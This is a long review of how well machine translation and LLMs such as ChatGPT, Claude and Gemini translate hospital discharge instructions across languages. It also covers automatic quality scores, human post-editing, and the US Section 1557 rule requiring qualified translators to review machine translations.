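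The team then asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese whether they would give each translation to a patient. Thirty saw the COMET grade and 35 saw a back-translation. The back-translation was much more useful for catching dangerous errors. Of the physicians who read it, 94 percent rejected a faulty instruction about two antibiotics, compared with 53 percent of those who saw the grade. Across all the sentences, though, the physicians who saw the grade did better when the researchers weighted each answer by the physician's confidence. They were better at recognizing translations that were fine.

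A back-translation therefore seems more useful when a person reads it than when a formula scores its similarity to the original. A physician reading it can see that a medicine is missing, while a single score averages that error with everything that was translated correctly.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, tried to automate this kind of reading. Their system works in four steps:

1. An LLM writes questions about the English source, such as "How often should the patient take the tablet?"
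2. It answers them using the source.
3. It answers them again using the back-translation.
4. Software compares the two sets of answers, and a mismatch suggests a translation error.

On the biomedical abstracts that Zouhar and colleagues collected, AskQE's accept-or-reject decisions matched those based on expert ratings 76 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for a similarity score on the back-translation and 61 and 64 percent for two versions of COMET. The average AskQE score fell only from 0.736 for the mildest errors to 0.688 for critical ones, so no cutoff could separate them cleanly.

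### LLMs as judges

Researchers can also ask an LLM to rate a translation or mark its errors. This can be more flexible than using a fixed formula, because researchers can instruct the model to check every dose and every "not". In the contest described by Lavie and colleagues, LLM judges were the best at ranking whole translation systems but worse than older scores, including BERTScore and chrF, at rating individual segments. Averaging over many segments can cancel out a judge's random mistakes, so a judge that ranks systems well may still misjudge the one document a patient receives.

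*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports "non-trivial" agreement between the errors that LLM judges marked and those that experts marked. The texts were translated test questions for AI systems, so the finding may not apply to patient instructions.

An LLM judge may also favor literal wording. For *HealMed* (2026), medical experts revised machine-translated questions and reference answers in eight languages, and an LLM judge graded other models' answers to them. Scores were lower with the expert-revised text in 18 of 24 combinations of language and dataset. The researchers suggest the judge may have been better matched to the literal phrasing of the machine translation. The differences were small, and the judge graded medical answers rather than translations. A judge with this preference would still tend to favor the same translations that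 back-translation does.

Evidence from other medical tasks also suggests caution about LLM judges. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five LLM judges with clinicians in which the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Combining several judges helped only a little. A judge that rates completeness well may still be poor at rating safety, so evaluators need to check its ratings on each criterion separately. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends having people review a sample of the judge's assessments, with the agreement between two human reviewers as the baseline. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, describes such judges as a way to monitor systems at scale, not as a replacement for clinicians.

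### Decisions a score can support

Automatic scores are useful for narrowing a list of translation systems. If one system scores far below the others on the same documents in the same language, a hospital can reasonably drop it before paying human raters. Small differences shouldn't determine which system it chooses, since Gemini came last on one of the checks and first on another. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) presents the automatic ranking from a general translation contest as provisional until human ratings replace it.

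Scores can also help with monitoring. Slator's *Researchers Propose Roadmap for Integrating AI Translation in Healthcare* describes a proposal for hospitals to track COMET and a version of chrF routinely, while translators check a representative sample from time to time. A sudden drop in scores after a software update would be a good reason to stop and investigate. Automatic checks are good at catching obvious failures, such as output in the wrong language. Reviewers can use low scores to decide which documents to check first, but they shouldn't skip a document because it scored high.

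None of this evidence supports using a score to approve an individual discharge sheet, to estimate how many patients would receive a dangerous error, or to conclude that Haitian Creole translations are as good as Spanish ones. Those decisions require people who read both languages to review the translations.

A hospital that still wants to use a cutoff could first test it on 50 translations that a linguist has approved. It would make one dangerous change to a copy of each, such as deleting a "not" or multiplying a dose by ten, and count how many altered copies still pass. If many do, the cutoff is useless for safety. Even if few do, the hospital should remain cautious, because planted errors may be easier to detect than natural ones. When Ki and colleagues planted errors, the average score was 0.815 for misspellings and 0.496 for changes of meaning, a much wider gap than they found between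 mild and critical errors in real machine translations.

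## What human reviewers found, language by language

Before ChatGPT, most studies of machine translation in hospitals tested Google Translate. *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019) found that 92 percent of 647 sentences from emergency department instructions were accurate in Spanish and 81 percent in Chinese. Taira and colleagues tested 20 common instructions in several more languages, and accuracy ranged from 94 percent in Spanish to 55 percent in Armenian, with Farsi at 67.5 percent. *Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation* (Brewster, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate with professional translators on 20 standardized instructions. Both systems did about as well as the professionals in Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese. In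 Haitian Creole, the rate of potentially clinically significant errors was 33.3 percent for ChatGPT, 23.3 percent for Google Translate and 8.3 percent for the professionals.

Those three percentages equal 20, 14 and 5 out of 60, so they probably count ratings, with three people rating each of the 20 documents. ChatGPT's 20 bad ratings could come from as few as seven documents, if the raters agreed, or from all 20, if no two raters flagged the same one. The professionals did much better either way, but 33 percent isn't the chance that a Haitian family would receive a dangerous translation.

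Later studies have mostly confirmed the good results in Spanish and the poor ones in languages with little text online. Their findings differ most for Chinese.

### Spanish

On August 2, 2024, Ray and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate 20 sets of pediatric instructions from real visits to a large academic medical center. Three professional medical translators scored the results alongside human translations. GPT-4o passed the equivalence test and made fewer mistranslations than the human translators did. The reviewers preferred the GPT-4o version in 52 percent of ratings. With a standard error of 6 points, the true share could be from about 40 to 64 percent, so the reviewers showed no clear preference for human work. Twenty documents are too few to find rare, dangerous errors.

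In the largest of the LLM tests, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, Carreras Tartak and her team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to translate 100 free-text emergency instructions into Spanish. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified medical interpreters scored the translations on five scales, with averages from 4.8 for fluency to 5.0 for completeness and severity. The one disagreement was over the Spanish word for "concussion", and in response the team suggested that future prompts could mention the patient's nationality or dialect.

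We should be somewhat cautious about scores this close to perfect. When Martos and colleagues had blinded translators score professional Spanish translations in Seattle, fluency averaged only 4.2. Claude may write better Spanish than the Seattle hospital's translation vendor, or the Boston reviewers may have been more generous. We can't tell which, because the Boston reviewers had no human translations to score alongside Claude's.

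The machine translations in the Seattle study came from Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, which is not an LLM. Its Spanish was also good. Raters found clinically significant errors in 10 of its 148 sections, the same number as in the professional translations. But the machine's 10 faulty sections came from eight of the 34 complete instruction sheets and the professionals' 10 came from four, so twice as many families would have received a sheet with such an error. The difference wasn't statistically significant (P = 0.22), but 34 sheets are too few to rule out a real difference.

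*Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026) compares human, GPT-4o and Google Translate versions of 53 instructions in Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Simplified Chinese, for a total of 477 translations. In Spanish, both systems were non-inferior to the human translations on adequacy, meaning and severity, but inferior on fluency. Fluency was also where Azure compared least well with professionals in Seattle, and where Claude had its lowest average score in Boston. Machine translations into Spanish therefore seem to lag mainly in style. The frequency of clinically significant errors did not differ significantly between humans and machines, but the study's non-inferiority margin applied only to average scores, not to error frequency.

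Kong and colleagues at UCSF tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate in Spanish, Chinese and Russian. *Harnessing Generative AI to Improve Patient Communication and Reduce Disparities* (Farrell, 2025) reports that they used 50 sets of emergency instructions. Professional translators translated the output back into English, and clinicians checked it for errors and possible harm. Both tools translated at least 90 percent of Spanish sentences accurately. Khoong, a co-author, says in the UCSF Action Research Center's *Five Questions about Machine Translation, with Elaine Khoong, MD, MS* that hospitals could consider machine translation for low-risk English-to-Spanish messages.

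Spanish translations did well on average, but clinicians in the Colorado study described by Lammert still found some serious errors. Larger models generally wrote more coherent Spanish, especially when the instructions were long and covered several medicines.

### Portuguese and Chinese

Portuguese results look much like the Spanish ones. In the 2026 comparison, GPT-4o and Google Translate again fell short only on fluency. In the 2024 study by Brewster and colleagues, raters gave the machine and professional translations similar scores in both languages. But they preferred the professional translation 43.3 percent of the time in Portuguese, more often than either machine version, and only 15 percent of the time in Spanish.

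Results for Chinese were conflicting. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy* found both systems non-inferior on all four scales, including fluency. In Seattle, Azure's Chinese translations had clinically significant errors in 77 of 148 sections (52 percent), compared with 29 (20 percent) for the professional translations. Thirty of the 34 complete machine-translated instructions contained at least one such error.

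The 2026 study's looser margin, 0.5 points instead of 0.2, doesn't explain the conflict, because Azure trailed the professionals by more than 0.9 points on both meaning and severity and would fail under either margin. The difference between LLMs and dedicated translation systems doesn't explain it either, because Google Translate and GPT-4o both passed.

The quality of the human translations may matter more. The 2026 study compared the machines with medical interpreters, who mainly work with speech, and Wu and colleagues point out that written translation is a separate profession. If the interpreters' written Chinese was mediocre, it would have been easier for the machines to match. Seattle used a professional translation vendor, but raters still found clinically significant errors in 20 of the vendor's 34 Chinese instructions (59 percent). Either the vendor struggled with Chinese or the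 raters were strict. Strict raters would have marked down both versions, though, so strictness probably doesn't fully explain why Azure did so much worse. The English texts also differed, and most of Seattle's came from templates for children's care.

UCSF's Chinese results are closer to the favorable ones. In interim results, Khoong reported in *Accuracy of GPT vs Google Translate* that GPT translated 94.6 percent of sentences accurately and Google 89.5 percent (P = 0.018). Google's accuracy was 81 percent in 2019, so it has probably improved, although the newer instructions may have been easier to translate.

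If the newer instructions averaged about 6.5 sentences, as the 2019 ones did, and errors were independent, then roughly 30 percent of GPT's Chinese instructions and half of Google's would contain at least one inaccurate sentence. Most of these sentences would do no harm, and Kong and colleagues put the potential for clinical harm at 6 percent or less. But if the worst result was three of 50 instruction sets, the true rate for that tool and language could be as high as about 17 percent.

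### Russian, Vietnamese and Albanian

Both tools tested at UCSF did worse in Russian than in Spanish or Chinese, though ChatGPT-4 was more accurate than Google Translate. ChatGPT-4 correctly translated an instruction to "hold the kidney medicine", while Google Translate turned it into an instruction to continue the medicine. Google Translate had made the same kind of mistake with "hold" in Spanish and Chinese in 2019.

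ChatGPT-3.5, an earlier version, did much worse. According to *A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate*, it mistranslated 3.8 percent of 132 sentences in Spanish, 24.2 percent in Vietnamese and 35.6 percent in Russian in May 2023. Google's error rates were 18.1, 10.6 and 41.6 percent, so ChatGPT made far fewer errors in Spanish but far more in Vietnamese. These rates include minor faults, such as changing "5 p.m." in the office hours to the 24-hour clock, which the Russian reviewer marked as an error. Each language also had only one reviewer, which makes the languages hard to compare.

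Wu and colleagues tested the public versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate in September 2024, with one translator for each language. In Albanian, the average scores out of 5 were 3.75, 3.56 and 3.19, respectively. In Vietnamese they were almost identical, at 3.69, 3.63 and 3.69. ChatGPT-4 made no errors that the translators considered harmful. Google Translate and Copilot each made some in two of the four Albanian instructions and in one of the four Portuguese ones. (That comes to six instructions, although the abstract counts five harmful errors.)

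ChatGPT-4's translations still had many problems. The Albanian translator noted an inaccurate diagnosis in two of the four documents, as well as unclear test names and poor syntax. The Vietnamese translator left no specific comments on any system. Four documents per language are also too few to establish that ChatGPT-4 is safe in any of the three languages.

In Seattle, Azure's Vietnamese translations were much worse than professional ones, even though Vietnamese was the only language where training on the hospital's own documents had helped. Raters found clinically significant errors in 41 percent of the sections Azure translated and 14 percent of those translated by professionals. For complete instructions, the figures were 82 and 38 percent.

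### Somali, Haitian Creole and other less-served languages

The worst results in any of these studies were in Somali. Martos and colleagues report clinically significant errors in 136 of Azure's 148 Somali sections (92 percent), compared with 19 (13 percent) for professional translators. Only one of the 34 machine-translated instructions had none. The average severity score was 2.43, between delaying care and impairing it. A hospital would have to check nearly every line of translations like these, even if it used them only as rough drafts. However, Azure is not an LLM, so these results don't show how ChatGPT or Claude would perform.

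Jue (2026) describes a small exercise at Harborview Medical Center, also in Seattle. The hospital's translation team tried to translate phrases that ChatGPT or Google Translate had already translated, without seeing the original English. They had only the machine's version to go on, much as a patient would. In Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali, both systems produced nonsensical phrases and made-up words. Jue doesn't give the number of phrases or the model version, so the exercise shows that these failures happen but not how often.

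Researchers often blame a shortage of online text. In Healio's *AI comparable to professional translation for patient discharges in some languages* (2024), Priscilla Gonzalez, a co-author of the Haitian Creole study, says the team hypothesized that any non-European language with a smaller digital footprint would have the same problem. A press release from the American Academy of Pediatrics, whose journal published the study, presents this hypothesis as a finding, although Haitian Creole was the only such language in the study.

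Later evidence partly supports the hypothesis. In the 2025 study by Brewster and colleagues, GPT-4o's Armenian translations were much worse than human translations. But when Taira and colleagues tested Google Translate, it was more accurate in Tagalog (90 percent) than in Chinese (82 percent), even though far more Chinese text is available. Martos and colleagues note that machines also have trouble with languages whose sentence structure is very different from that of English, such as Chinese.

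Careful prompting may make up for some of the missing text. For *Labadain-MedQA*, researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash ten sample translations into Tetun, then had it revise its spelling using rules and a list of words that LLMs often get wrong. Health professionals rated the result about 0.4 points below the human translations across accuracy and fluency. The gap is far smaller than Azure's in Somali, but the texts were not patient instructions and the raters did not count harmful errors.

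### Error rates side by side

| Language | Study | System | Text | Clinically significant errors, machine | Same, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Khoong and colleagues, 2019 | Google Translate | Real emergency instructions | 2% of sentences | Not tested |
| Spanish | Carreras Tartak | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Real emergency instructions | 0 of 100 documents, after review of one | Not tested |
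| Spanish | Martos and colleagues | Azure (not an LLM) | Real pediatric instructions | 7% of sections | 7% |
| Chinese | Khoong and colleagues, 2019 | Google Translate | Real emergency instructions | 8% of sentences | Not tested |
| Chinese | Martos and colleagues | Azure (not an LLM) | Real pediatric instructions | 52% of sections | 20% |
| Spanish, Chinese and Russian | Kong and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate | Real emergency instructions | At most 6% | Not tested |
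| Portuguese | Wu and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 | Instructions written for the study | 0 of 4 documents | Not tested |
| Albanian | Wu and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 | Instructions written for the study | 0 of 4 documents | Not tested |
| Vietnamese | Wu and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 | Instructions written for the study | 0 of 4 documents | Not tested |
| Vietnamese | Martos and colleagues | Azure (not an LLM) | Real pediatric instructions | 41% of sections | 14% |
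| Haitian Creole | Brewster and colleagues, 2024 | ChatGPT-4 | Standardized pediatric instructions | 33% (probably of ratings) | 8% |
| Haitian Creole | Brewster and colleagues, 2024 | Google Translate | Standardized pediatric instructions | 23% (probably of ratings) | 8% |
| Somali | Martos and colleagues | Azure (not an LLM) | Real pediatric instructions | 92% of sections | 13% |

The safest comparisons are between machine and professional translation within a row, which only the Seattle and Haitian Creole rows allow. The Seattle rows can also be compared with one another to some extent because they used the same English documents, but different people rated each language. Azure's 85-point gap between Spanish and Somali is far too large to be explained by differences between raters, since the professional rates for those languages were only 6 points apart. The 11-point gap between Chinese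 and Vietnamese could easily come from the raters.

Rows that count sentences can't be compared directly with rows that count sections or documents. For example, Google's 2 percent in Spanish is a share of sentences, while Azure's 7 percent is a share of Seattle sections, which had 30 to 80 words each. If each section had two to five sentences, Google's rate would be about 5 to 11 percent of sections, a range that includes Azure's rate. The three ChatGPT-4 rows with four documents each are too small to compare with any other row. The UCSF row combines two tools and three languages, so it can't show which tool or language was safest.

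Ray and colleagues have no row because their main result is a quality score, not an error rate.

### Old models and new ones

Most of these results describe models that their makers have since replaced, and the evidence is older than its publication dates suggest. Wu and colleagues published their study in April 2026 but tested chatbots from September 2024, and the Boston study, published in January 2026, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the discharge-instruction studies that name their model used one released in 2026. Anyaegbuna and colleagues tested later models, such as GPT-5.1, but had no human raters.

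Of the tests rated by humans, the one with the newest models covered translation of breast imaging reports into Arabic. In *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran five reports through GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini (listed as 3.6 Flash/3.1 Pro) on February 28, 2026. All three models received the same prompt, with instructions to use patient-friendly Arabic and keep every measurement, recommendation and mention of left or right. Fifty radiologists then rated the translations without knowing which model had produced them.

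Gemini averaged 3.73 out of 5, DeepSeek 3.54 and GPT-5 3.03. Only 6 percent of the radiologists' average ratings for GPT-5 were 4 or higher, compared with 40 percent for Gemini. None of the 15 translations confused left and right.

These scores are mediocre for recent models, but it is hard to tell what they mean for safety. The study included no human translations, so we don't know whether the same radiologists would have given a professional's work 3.5 or 4.8. Ratings on the eight scales were also so closely correlated that they probably reflect one general impression. A radiologist who disliked GPT-5's style may have marked it down for safety as well. The study also used only five reports, and having 50 raters doesn't make up for that.

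Arabic itself may be part of the difficulty. The review *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* describes a study in which bilingual clinicians judged translations less accurate in Arabic than in Hindi, Spanish, Tagalog, Vietnamese or Mandarin.

GPT-4 seems to have made fewer errors in discharge instructions than GPT-3.5, and newer models probably make fewer still. Measuring the improvement, and checking whether it extends to Somali or Tigrinya, would require new human ratings.

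### Kinds of error

In the 2023 comparison of ChatGPT-3.5 and Google Translate, ChatGPT made fewer errors overall (84 against 93), but more of its errors changed the meaning (46 percent, or about 39, against 28 percent, or about 26, for Google). Nearly half of Google's errors were awkward phrasing, which patients can notice much more easily than a change in meaning and which may lead them to suspect a mistake.

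A translation can omit important information and still read well. One translation in the Seattle study left out an action plan's instruction for a child who feels unwell to take rescue and controller medicines. ChatGPT-4 dropped the word "fetal" from "fetal heart rate" in Albanian, so a pregnant woman might think the result was her own. In 2019, Google's Chinese translation of a prescription omitted the name Valium but kept the dose, so it read as an instruction to take 5 mg of "muscle spasm".

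Many errors come from choosing the wrong sense of a word. Google Translate turned "ED", for emergency department, into "education department" in Chinese. In Albanian, it translated the "dates" in instructions about bleeding in pregnancy as "appointments". In Armenian, it translated "ibuprofen" as "anti-tank missile" in instructions for treating pain. Patients are unlikely to act on an error that absurd, but they could easily follow a plausible one, such as "Keep taking kidney medicine".

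Several of the published examples involve timing, though few involve a wrong number. In one, the English instructions were to see a primary care doctor the next day for refills, and to seek care immediately for confusion or severe abdominal pain. Google's Chinese translation merged the two, so patients with those symptoms seemed to be told both to visit the family doctor for refills tomorrow and to seek treatment immediately. In another, the English instructions were to wear lidocaine patches for 12 hours and leave them off for 12, but the Spanish translation was worded as if the patches were a device to plug in and turn off.

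Invented text ranges from single words, as at Harborview, to whole passages. ChatGPT-3.5, unlike Google, replaced the last paragraph of the circumcision leaflet with made-up information in both Russian and Vietnamese. The Russian reviewer also found that the list of warning signs, including bleeding, fever and pus, was unrelated to the English.

The last kind is wrong register, meaning language that is too formal, too technical or not what patients say. It can affect care, though reviewers may treat it as a matter of style. All three systems tested by Wu and colleagues had trouble with "PCP" (primary care physician) in Portuguese and Albanian. A patient who doesn't recognize the term won't know which doctor to call. Google Translate also replaced the English acronym for a condition with the Portuguese one, which the translator said patients would not recognize. ChatGPT-4 added an explanation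 of the acronym instead.

The English text affects how often these errors occur. In the 2019 study by Khoong and colleagues, the odds of an inaccurate translation were 2.6 times as high for sentences with spelling or grammar mistakes, in both Spanish and Chinese. When a clinician typed "low back stain" instead of "strain", Google translated it as a spot on the back. In Chinese, 25 percent of sentences with such mistakes had the potential for significant harm, compared with 8 percent of all sentences and 16 percent of medication instructions. Khoong and colleagues advise clinicians to check their spelling, avoid jargon and slang, and have patients read the translation while someone explains the instructions aloud.

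## Human review before a translation reaches the patient

In post-editing, a human linguist corrects a machine translation before it is used. For most medical instructions, federal rules require a qualified translator to review the machine translation. In the main test of post-editing for discharge instructions, the edited translations scored about as well as professional ones, sometimes better, and took less than half the time. The test used only 20 short texts, which is too few to measure how often editors miss a dangerous error.

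### Post-editing in six languages

In a 2025 study, Brewster and colleagues used free-text instructions that physicians had written for children leaving a large urban hospital in 2023. The texts averaged 75 words and read at a 10th- to 12th-grade level. ChatGPT-4o translated each one, and a linguist from LanguageLine, a commercial translation company, corrected the result. A different LanguageLine linguist translated the English from scratch. The 42 raters (linguists, clinicians and family caregivers) scored the uncorrected, corrected and fully human translations out of 5. The rating linguists came from another company, so they weren't grading their colleagues' work.

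| Language | ChatGPT-4o alone, against professional | Post-edited, against professional | Minutes to post-edit | Minutes to translate from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Generally lower | Similar | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| Armenian | Much lower (2.4 against 3.6) | Higher (3.9 against 3.6) | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Bengali | Similar (3.6 against 3.5) | Higher | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Chinese | Generally lower | Similar | 7.4 | 18.8 |
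| Somali | Much lower | Similar overall, lower on adequacy and fluency | 3.9 | 21.0 |
| Spanish | Similar | Higher | 9.0 | 16.5 |

The scores in brackets are for overall quality. Post-editing raised the Armenian score by 1.5 points, to slightly above the professional translation's score. In Spanish, where ChatGPT alone matched the professionals, the post-edited translations scored 4.7 for adequacy, compared with 4.3 for the professional ones. Editors start from a complete draft and can spend their time improving it, which may explain why post-editing sometimes beat translation from scratch. The editors and translators were different people, so the editors may also have been better linguists.

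Raters preferred the post-edited version 46.5 percent of the time and the professional one 28.4 percent. In the remaining quarter of cases, they preferred ChatGPT alone or had no preference. For Bengali, they chose the post-edited version 53.6 percent of the time and ChatGPT alone 22.1 percent, even though ChatGPT's scores were as good as the professionals'. For Armenian, they chose ChatGPT alone only 5 percent of the time. Somali was the only language in which the post-edited version did not come first. Raters chose it 38.3 percent of the time and the professional translation 42.5 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

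"Similar" in the table means only that the difference was not statistically significant, because the researchers set no equivalence margin.

Post-editing took an average of 7.1 minutes per text, compared with 16.8 for translation from scratch. At the same pace, instructions of 243 words, the median length in Seattle, would take about 23 minutes to edit or 55 to translate. A translator with six working hours could finish about 15 such sheets a day instead of six or seven. These times cover only the linguists' own work, not queues or administration. Faster editing should shorten the queue, but it won't help families who leave after the translation office closes.

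ChatGPT's Somali translations were among its worst, yet editing them took only 3.9 minutes per text, about a third of the time for Armenian. The edited Somali still scored below professional translations on adequacy and fluency. Perhaps the linguists edited too lightly and left errors in place. If only one or two linguists worked in each language, the difference in editing time could also reflect how fast those people work.

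### What the federal rule requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the current rule implementing it in 2024. The rule applies to virtually every organization in the health care system, according to an explainer by the National Health Law Program (2025), an advocacy group.

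The official online text, eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation in any of three situations:

- The text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Meeting any one of these is enough. A discharge sheet with medicine doses clearly meets the second and usually the third, while a note about parking probably meets none.

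Under the rule, a bilingual nurse doesn't automatically count as a qualified translator. A qualified translator must have shown proficiency in writing and understanding both written languages, be able to translate accurately and impartially with the necessary specialized vocabulary, and follow translators' ethical principles. The language requirement for interpreters covers spoken language instead, so a good interpreter may not be qualified to approve a written translation.

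The regulation covers only the three situations above, and it doesn't specify when the review has to happen. Researchers sometimes describe it as broader. Lopez and colleagues, for instance, say that a human must review machine translations before they reach patients.

In a letter of December 5, 2024, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557*, HHS lets staff use a machine translation right away if the situation is urgent and a translator can't check it in time. HHS gives the example of an emergency medical technician who has to treat a patient at once and has no other language help. A qualified translator must still check the translation as soon as practicable. When a text doesn't require review, HHS says patients should be warned that the translation may contain errors.

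The letter doesn't cover an ordinary evening discharge when no translator is on duty. A hospital could call that urgent, but it is very different from the ambulance example, and a hospital that relied on the exception every night would have trouble defending the practice. The letter is guidance on how HHS interprets the rule and does not bind the public.

The basic policy predates ChatGPT. Slator, a translation trade publication, reported that HHS accepted automated translation under an earlier version of the rules, as long as a qualified translator reviewed it and edited it as needed.

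### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The review requirement remained in effect through July 2026, although the federal government had withdrawn much of the policy around it since the start of 2025. On March 1, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, making English the official language of the United States. The order revoked one from 2000 that had told agencies to write language-access guidance for the organizations they fund, according to a Justice Department notice in the Federal Register (2025). The department withdrew its 2002 guidance that April and issued new guidance in July, according to a timeline in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *President Trump and DOJ Recommended Agencies Narrow Language Access Resources* (2025).

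The National Health Law Program argues in *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* that the order and the July guidance apply only to federal agencies and don't change what hospitals that receive federal money must do. That reading fits the law, because an executive order can't by itself repeal a regulation that HHS issued under a statute. The order could still matter in practice. In *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States*, KFF expects it to make language services less available.

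In *Tennessee v. Kennedy* (October 2025), a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the Section 1557 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The court did not vacate the language-access section, and HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the rest of the rule remains in force. In a press release on the decision, HHS said it would continue to enforce the protections against national-origin discrimination, which include language access. HHS also disavowed several older civil rights documents in January 2026, but *Rescission of Office for Civil Rights Documents under Executive Order 14192* does not list the December 2024 letter among them.

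The change with the most potential to weaken language access came in July 2026, when HHS ended liability for disparate impact under its Title VI regulations, effective immediately. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. HHS's regulations had also covered disparate impact, meaning practices that harm one group more than others even if nobody intends it, such as a hospital giving everyone instructions in English. HHS said it would continue to act against intentional discrimination, with statistical disparities as one possible form of evidence.

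HHS's older language guidance relied on the provision about unintended effects, which its *Summary of Guidance to Federal Financial Assistance Recipients Regarding Title VI* cites as part of the legal basis for requiring meaningful access. The July change therefore makes it harder to bring a Title VI complaint about English-only instructions. But the change applies only to Title VI, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes. The Section 1557 rule has its own explicit translation requirements. The eCFR text still contained the review requirement on July 20, 2026, three days before HHS announced the Title VI change.

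Section 1557 takes its ban on national-origin discrimination from Title VI, so an opponent could later argue in court that detailed translation duties also go beyond intentional discrimination. The Mississippi court did not decide that question. For now, a hospital should assume it needs a qualified translator to review machine-translated discharge instructions.

### A workable procedure

The rule leaves hospitals to work out the details, such as how to choose software, protect patients' data and check that reviewers do their job. Lopez and colleagues offer a roadmap for this. They recommend starting with the documents and languages that the software handles well, such as routine discharge summaries in Spanish, and leaving harder work, such as Korean consent forms for surgery, to human translators. A hospital could sort its documents roughly like this:

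| Text | Language with good test results, such as Spanish | Language with poor or no test results, such as Somali |
|---|---|---|
| Parking, visiting hours, directions | Machine translation with a warning about possible errors | Human translation, reused as a template |
| Routine discharge instructions | Machine draft, then post-editing | Human translation, unless a pilot shows that post-editing is safe and faster |
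| Consent forms, complex medicine schedules | Human translation, or post-editing with a second reviewer | Human translation with a second reviewer |

Appointment messages are harder to classify by risk. Brewster and colleagues suggest that fully automated translation may be acceptable for low-risk tasks such as scheduling, in languages that meet strict standards. But a patient who gets the wrong date may miss a follow-up visit. A hospital could avoid most of that risk by having a translator approve a fixed template and letting the scheduling system insert the date, time and phone number.

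For post-editing, the record system would generate a draft as soon as a clinician requests a translation, and the translator would edit it in the same program. The software must not send patients' details to a service that stores them. Lopez and colleagues recommend either a private copy of the model or a contract under which the vendor keeps neither the input nor the output. Stanford Health Care, for example, has a private connection to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure service. Hospitals that use outside agencies would need new contracts, because many agencies would otherwise ignore the draft and translate from scratch.

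The translator should compare the draft with the clinician's original English, first checking every dose, date, medicine name and "not", and then reading for style. A poor draft can take longer to correct than a new translation takes to write, so translators need to be free to discard it. In the 2025 study, correcting Armenian drafts saved less than two minutes per text compared with translating from scratch.

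Patients should receive the English text with the translation. A pharmacist or a bilingual relative can then check a sentence that looks wrong, and an emergency doctor can see what the first hospital advised. Numbering the instructions the same way in both versions would help people find the matching line. Jue recommends that a qualified interpreter go through the instructions with the patient by phone or video, or that a professional translation team review them. An interpreter lets the patient ask questions, but one who works only from the English won't notice a mistake in the printed translation.

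Hospitals also need a record of what the software got wrong. In the roadmap, each entry includes the model, its first draft, the final version, the type of document, the language, the translator, any harmful errors and the time spent editing. A manager could use these entries to see, for example, that most serious corrections in Vietnamese involve medicine names, or that editors approve Somali drafts suspiciously quickly.

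This log contains only the errors that editors caught. To estimate how many they missed, a hospital can have two translators independently check the same sample. Suppose the first finds 20 serious errors, the second finds 15, and 10 errors are on both lists. The second translator found 10 of the first one's 20 errors, so she probably found about half of all the errors, which puts the total at about 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain undetected. The method assumes that one translator's misses are unrelated to the other's, but both can easily miss an error that reads fluently, so the real number is probably higher.

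Lopez and colleagues suggest testing a new system on old documents and then running a small trial, perhaps for two weeks in one language, before using it on patients. They also suggest repeating both after a significant change to the model. Vendors can update a model without the hospital doing anything, so the contract should fix the version or require notice of changes.

Hospitals' accounts so far mostly describe preparing for this kind of system. At Beth Israel Deaconess, Carreras Tartak and her team presented their Spanish test as groundwork for clinical use. They argue for a model that the hospital controls, partly because clinicians already use tools such as Google Translate informally, and nobody can audit the results. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, another Boston system, also favor combining software with human oversight, according to the system's *Lost in Translation*. In one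 of their studies, Spanish-speaking surgical patients watched simulated appointments with AI and human interpreters. The patients liked AI for quick, routine exchanges and human interpreters for complex or emotional ones, but above all they wanted to choose which to use.

The deployment that Lopez and colleagues use as their model picked out mental health messages from people in crisis, rather than translating text, and alerted staff through Slack, a workplace chat program they already used. The developers tested it on past messages first, and clinicians decided how many false alarms and missed cases they could tolerate. Those steps make sense for translation too, but experience with detecting crisis messages doesn't show that editors will catch a mistranslated dose.

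### The dispute over mandatory review

Supporters of mandatory review worry about errors that nobody notices, because the clinician who printed the translation usually can't read it and the patient can't check it against the English. After the Harborview exercise, Jue recommended against using Google Translate or LLMs without verification by a certified translator. She also warned that the risk is greater for rarer languages.

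One objection to requiring human review is that rare languages have the fewest translators. If nobody can review a Tigrinya translation before the patient leaves, the patient gets the English sheet, perhaps with an interpreter's explanation. The hospital must still take "reasonable steps" to provide meaningful access, but that standard is vague, while handing out an unreviewed machine translation of a dosing schedule breaks a specific rule. A cautious hospital lawyer might therefore prefer the English sheet even if the translation would have helped the patient more.

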